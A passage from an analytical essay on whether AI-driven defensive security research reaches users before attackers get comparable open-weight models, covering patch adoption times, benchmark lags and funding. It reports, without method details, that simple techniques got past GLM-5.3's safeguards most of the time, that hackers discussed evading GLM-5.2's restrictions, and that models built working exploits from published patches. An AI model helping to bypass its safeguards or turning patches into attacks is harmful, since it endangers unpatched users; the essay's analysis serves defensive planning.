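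The half-day is a guess, and reviewing a simple patch may take ten minutes. Even then, the reviewer would cost about $19, more than the AI at the lower price. For this kind of work, a sensible gift would include several times as much money for people as for AI. Glasswing provided 25 times as much for AI as for people. That is reasonable for partners such as Microsoft, which employ engineers to act on what they find, but it doesn't suit volunteers.

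### Dividing up the AI companies' computing power

As agents do more of the research, how an AI company divides its computing power becomes a funding decision in itself. The company can use a chip to serve customers, to develop its next model or to work on defense. If it spent $10 billion a year on computing and reserved 5% for defense, that share would be worth $500 million a year, five times the credits Anthropic promised for Glasswing.

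Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI want developers to promise such a share in advance, or to put it under the control of a separate body that cares mainly about safety. A company gives up little by promising early, but once agents are extremely valuable, every hour given to defense will mean turning away a paying customer or falling behind a competitor. A company that reserves 5% by itself bears the whole loss. If all the leading companies agreed to the same share, none would lose ground to the others, although any could gain by quietly breaking the agreement.

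In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known pledge of this kind, promising 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%. Outsiders could not have checked whether OpenAI was keeping its pledge, because companies do not publish how they divide their computing power. A pledge would be more credible if an auditor could see the company's records and report each quarter how much computing power it had used and for what.

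Forethought suggests getting support in advance from the people who control computing power. This would cost less than lobbying for a law, but it works only as long as those people stay in charge and can resist pressure from investors.

Without such efforts, AI companies may not turn to defensive research until they have automated AI research. Paleka (2025) argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research, because faster AI research makes everything else easier later. In the meantime, these companies care about other jobs mainly as a way to raise or earn money. Paleka expected a year or two in which public models would do much worse on other work than they could, simply because the most talented people had not tried to make them good at it.

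This delay has largely not affected defensive work on software, because proving code correct and repairing it take the same skills as building AI. Companies also have some selfish reasons to pay for safety research, since a model that deceives its users is a bad product. The delay is more likely to affect work that is very different from AI engineering, such as interpreting unusual genetic sequences from sewage or working out what an old pump controller does. Outsiders can shorten it by preparing the realistic examples, recorded expert decisions and scoring methods that a developer would need to train a model for these tasks. A few experts could assemble a useful collection for one task in months, and any company that wanted to help could start with that.

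## Whether the defenses would be in use in time

Even a well-funded defense has to reach the people it protects before attackers have similar tools. The strongest models are closed at first, so their developers can choose who uses them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up some months later. A defense arrives in time if

research time + adoption time < time until attackers can use a comparable model

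with both sides counted from the day defenders get the new model. Automated research shortens only the research time. In the best-documented case the right-hand side was about five months, while US hospitals take more than a year to patch their software.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers measure the open-weight lag by finding the earliest closed model that did at least as well on a test as a given open model, then taking the time between the two releases. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and several groups measured its lag.

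The general index in the table comes from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?* Two rows come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the other two from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index of capabilities | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
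| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of all capabilities | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated attacks on networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

AISI's short tasks each test one skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. In The Last Ones, one of its simulated attacks, the attacker has to complete 32 steps in order on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether such models lack the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

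Public tests may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

The lag of open models behind closed ones also changes over time. For hacking, AISI measured a lag of 6–10 months through most of 2025 and 4–7 months in July 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October, gives the latest estimate. The two groups use different tests, so open models have not necessarily fallen further behind. But AISI had warned that its July result did not show whether open models would soon match the large jumps that closed ones made in April. For general capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May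 2026.

METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so a model six months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2<sup>6/3.6</sup>, or about 3.2. If the best public models can do 27-hour tasks half the time, open models six months behind would do tasks of about 8.5 hours at the same success rate. Faster AI progress would widen this gap without giving defenders more time. If horizons doubled every 1.8 months, a six-month lag would mean a factor of 10, but a hospital would still have only six months to install its updates.

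### The head start since April

The months since Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview are a natural test of what defenders can do with a head start.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 partners |
| By August | Four closed models able to complete The Last Ones | The public, with safeguards |
| Due by July 27 | Kimi K3 | Anyone, as an open-weight model |
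| About August 28 | GLM-5.3 | Anyone, as an open-weight model |

The head start over users of other closed models was short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack three weeks after Mythos Preview, according to AESOP Academy (2026), and is probably the earliest of the four public models. But the developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban users, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do once people have downloaded it.

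Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was still less capable than Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the best models did so in 20 of them.

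GLM-5.3 came closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on August 14 but held back its weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, judged that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time but never got past those of Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells the competing Claude models.

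Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up. It completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was Irregular's best result for an open model but still behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Counting back Barry's 6–7 months from August would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of about February, before Mythos Preview existed. The 20 weeks from April 7 to August 28 are therefore the shortest reasonable estimate of the head start.

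Open-source maintainers took two weeks on average to patch the serious flaws they did fix, so twenty weeks was long enough to repair almost any single flaw but far too short to repair thousands. By September, Anthropic had reported perhaps 3,700 flaws, assuming reports arrived at a steady rate, and maintainers had patched 421 of them. Mozilla, by contrast, had fixed 271 flaws in a single release of Firefox.

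### From a published fix to a working attack

A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new code, work out what was wrong, and attack anyone who has not updated. This used to take an expert a long time. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It did the same with 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and those attacks gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

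By autumn an open-weight model could do similar work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from anyone who visited it. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

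The attacks were harder than they seem from those figures. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on experiments and preparation. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about another $100,000. Even so, no provider's safeguards stopped any of the attempts on Firefox.

These were laboratory demonstrations, and attackers exploit very few published flaws in practice. But the results suggest that users have less time to update than is commonly assumed. By convention, the finder of a flaw waits about 45 days after a patch becomes available before publishing the details, but an agent that can work from the patch doesn't need those details.

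Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If fixes become public at an even rate through the week and ship with the next release, 71% are public for more than two days before they ship, and 93% for more than 12 hours. With daily releases, none would be public for two days, but half would still be public for at least 12 hours. Ament and colleagues therefore also recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

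Attackers adopt new tools quickly. Nine days after the release of GLM-5.2, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the model's restrictions.

### A timing model

If research would take time *R* at the old pace, automation speeds it up by a factor of *s*, and adoption takes time *A*, people are protected after *R*/*s* + *A*. Two invented but plausible cases illustrate this.

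In the software case, a team looks for the most serious flaws in a widely used open-source library and prepares tested patches. This work takes six months at the old pace. Adoption takes eight months: one for the maintainers to accept the patches, one until the next release, and six for other companies to distribute the new version and for users to install it.

In the biological case, researchers take three years at the old pace to develop a way to recognize unfamiliar viruses in sewage data. Adoption takes another two years, because health agencies have to test the method, sign agreements with sampling sites and decide who will act on an alarm. Both cases assume that the labor share is 0.9 and that labor becomes ten times faster, which gives a speed-up of 5.3.

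| | Software case | Biological case |
|---|---|---|
| Research at the old pace, then adoption | 14 months | 60 months |
| Automated research, then adoption | 9.1 months | 30.8 months |
| Instant research, then adoption | 8 months | 24 months |
| Automated research, with three quarters of adoption done beforehand | 3.1 months | 12.8 months |
| Time until attackers have a comparable model | 4.7 months | 6 months |

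The 4.7-month figure is the 20 weeks between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. The six-month figure is CAISI's lag for all capabilities, used here because AISI warns that its hacking results are not evidence about other skills.

Automating research alone would not get the defenses into use in time in either case, even if it made research instant. In the software case, adoption takes up 57% of the total time at the old pace of research and 88% at the faster one. Doubling the speed of research again would then save about two weeks, whereas halving adoption time would save four months. The patches would be in use in time only if adoption took less than 3.6 months.

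The biological defense would miss the six-month deadline even with most of the adoption work done in advance. But an attacker who gets advice about a pathogen from a model still has to produce it. If that took another year of laboratory work, the deadline would move to 18 months. The prepared system would then be ready five months early, while the unprepared one would still be a year late.

Defenders cannot count on that extra year. Moulange draws on a RAND study of why biology generally favors attackers. An attacker can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens and try again after a failure, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. A pathogen also spreads by itself, but a vaccine has to be made and delivered dose by dose. Defenders' main advantages are that they have more money and can mostly work in the open.

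### Can institutions use the time?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period before a dangerous capability spreads. Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from malicious people by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models. Toner objects that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling. If a bomb needed less uranium each year, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone who owned land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The resources needed for a given AI capability are falling quickly. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

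On this view, governments cannot stop the spread but can use the time before it. They can also lengthen this buffer by modestly delaying open releases or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, since the buffer begins when people can clearly see a capability coming. Z.ai's two-week delay, for example, would have allowed about 46 more patches at the rate maintainers were then fixing the flaws Anthropic had reported. Earlier forecasts could add much more time. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's warning that its models were close to giving such help.

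*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argues that restricting what AI systems can do is not enough, and that societies should build their general capacity to adapt. *Always Account for Adaptation* warns against assuming that institutions will stay as slow as they seem. In early March 2020, people following COVID-19 closely often thought that Western countries would never respond in time, but many governments closed schools and borders within weeks.

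That comparison is only partly encouraging. Governments acted once people were dying, and they could close schools overnight, but a government order can't make a 20-year-old pump controller updatable. An adaptation buffer is valuable because it comes before the harm, but that is also when institutions are hardest to hurry.

Others doubt that institutions can keep up with attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an exchange about whether releasing open-weight models helps defenders. Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, a model-sharing site that had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach. He said a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot.

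Each describes a different kind of defender. Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model the same day, and an open model lets them do so without sending private data to another company. The hospital cannot act until its device makers do. Since April, Toner's strategy has likewise worked for companies that control their own software but done much less for projects and users that depend on others to act. Toner also accepts that it might fail if AI advances very fast, or if several new threats arrive within a few years.

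### Ways to shorten adoption time

Automatic updates require the least effort from users, who don't have to know that a flaw exists, but they could also spread a mistake to everyone at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A company can reduce this risk by sending an update to 1% of its customers and waiting a day before sending the rest. That would still get the patch to most people within the 48 hours GLM-5.3 had to build its attacks. The method works well for browsers and phones, but an update that restarts a waterworks controller at the wrong moment could do more harm than the flaw.

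Paying maintainers to assess and accept fixes would address the delay before a release. In November, about 4,460 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had no patch. If each took half a day of a skilled reviewer's time, all of them would take about ten person-years. At $200,000 a year, that is roughly $2 million, a fiftieth of the AI credits promised for Glasswing. Half a day is probably too little for the hardest flaws, but even five times the cost would be only a tenth of those credits.

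Finding reviewers whom the maintainers trust is harder than finding the money. Funders could start by paying existing maintainers to work more hours and paying newcomers to work alongside them before more reports arrive. Anthropic has a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process reports. That work will be useful again with every new model, because the same people can review whatever it finds.

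Agreeing on the terms of vaccine trials before an outbreak could remove some of the delay. In the Bundibugyo outbreak, the trial of Ervebo began at least two months after WHO's advisers recommended it. Countries and vaccine makers can agree in advance on a standard trial plan, on who pays if a volunteer is harmed, and on how blood samples will cross borders. Ethics committees can also review most of the plan in advance, leaving only the details of the new virus to review during the outbreak. Such an agreement would not shorten the trial, and a new government might refuse to honor it.

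Purchasing rules could help with equipment that is hard to update. A group of hospitals could refuse to buy a scanner unless its maker promises to supply patches within 30 days, lets technicians install them without a long shutdown, and lists the scanner's software components. A national health service or a big buying group has far more influence over a large manufacturer than a single hospital does.

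New purchasing rules apply only to new equipment, so they would be too slow for the present generation of models. Hospitals usually renew support contracts before they need to replace the devices, so they could ask for faster patches in those contracts first.
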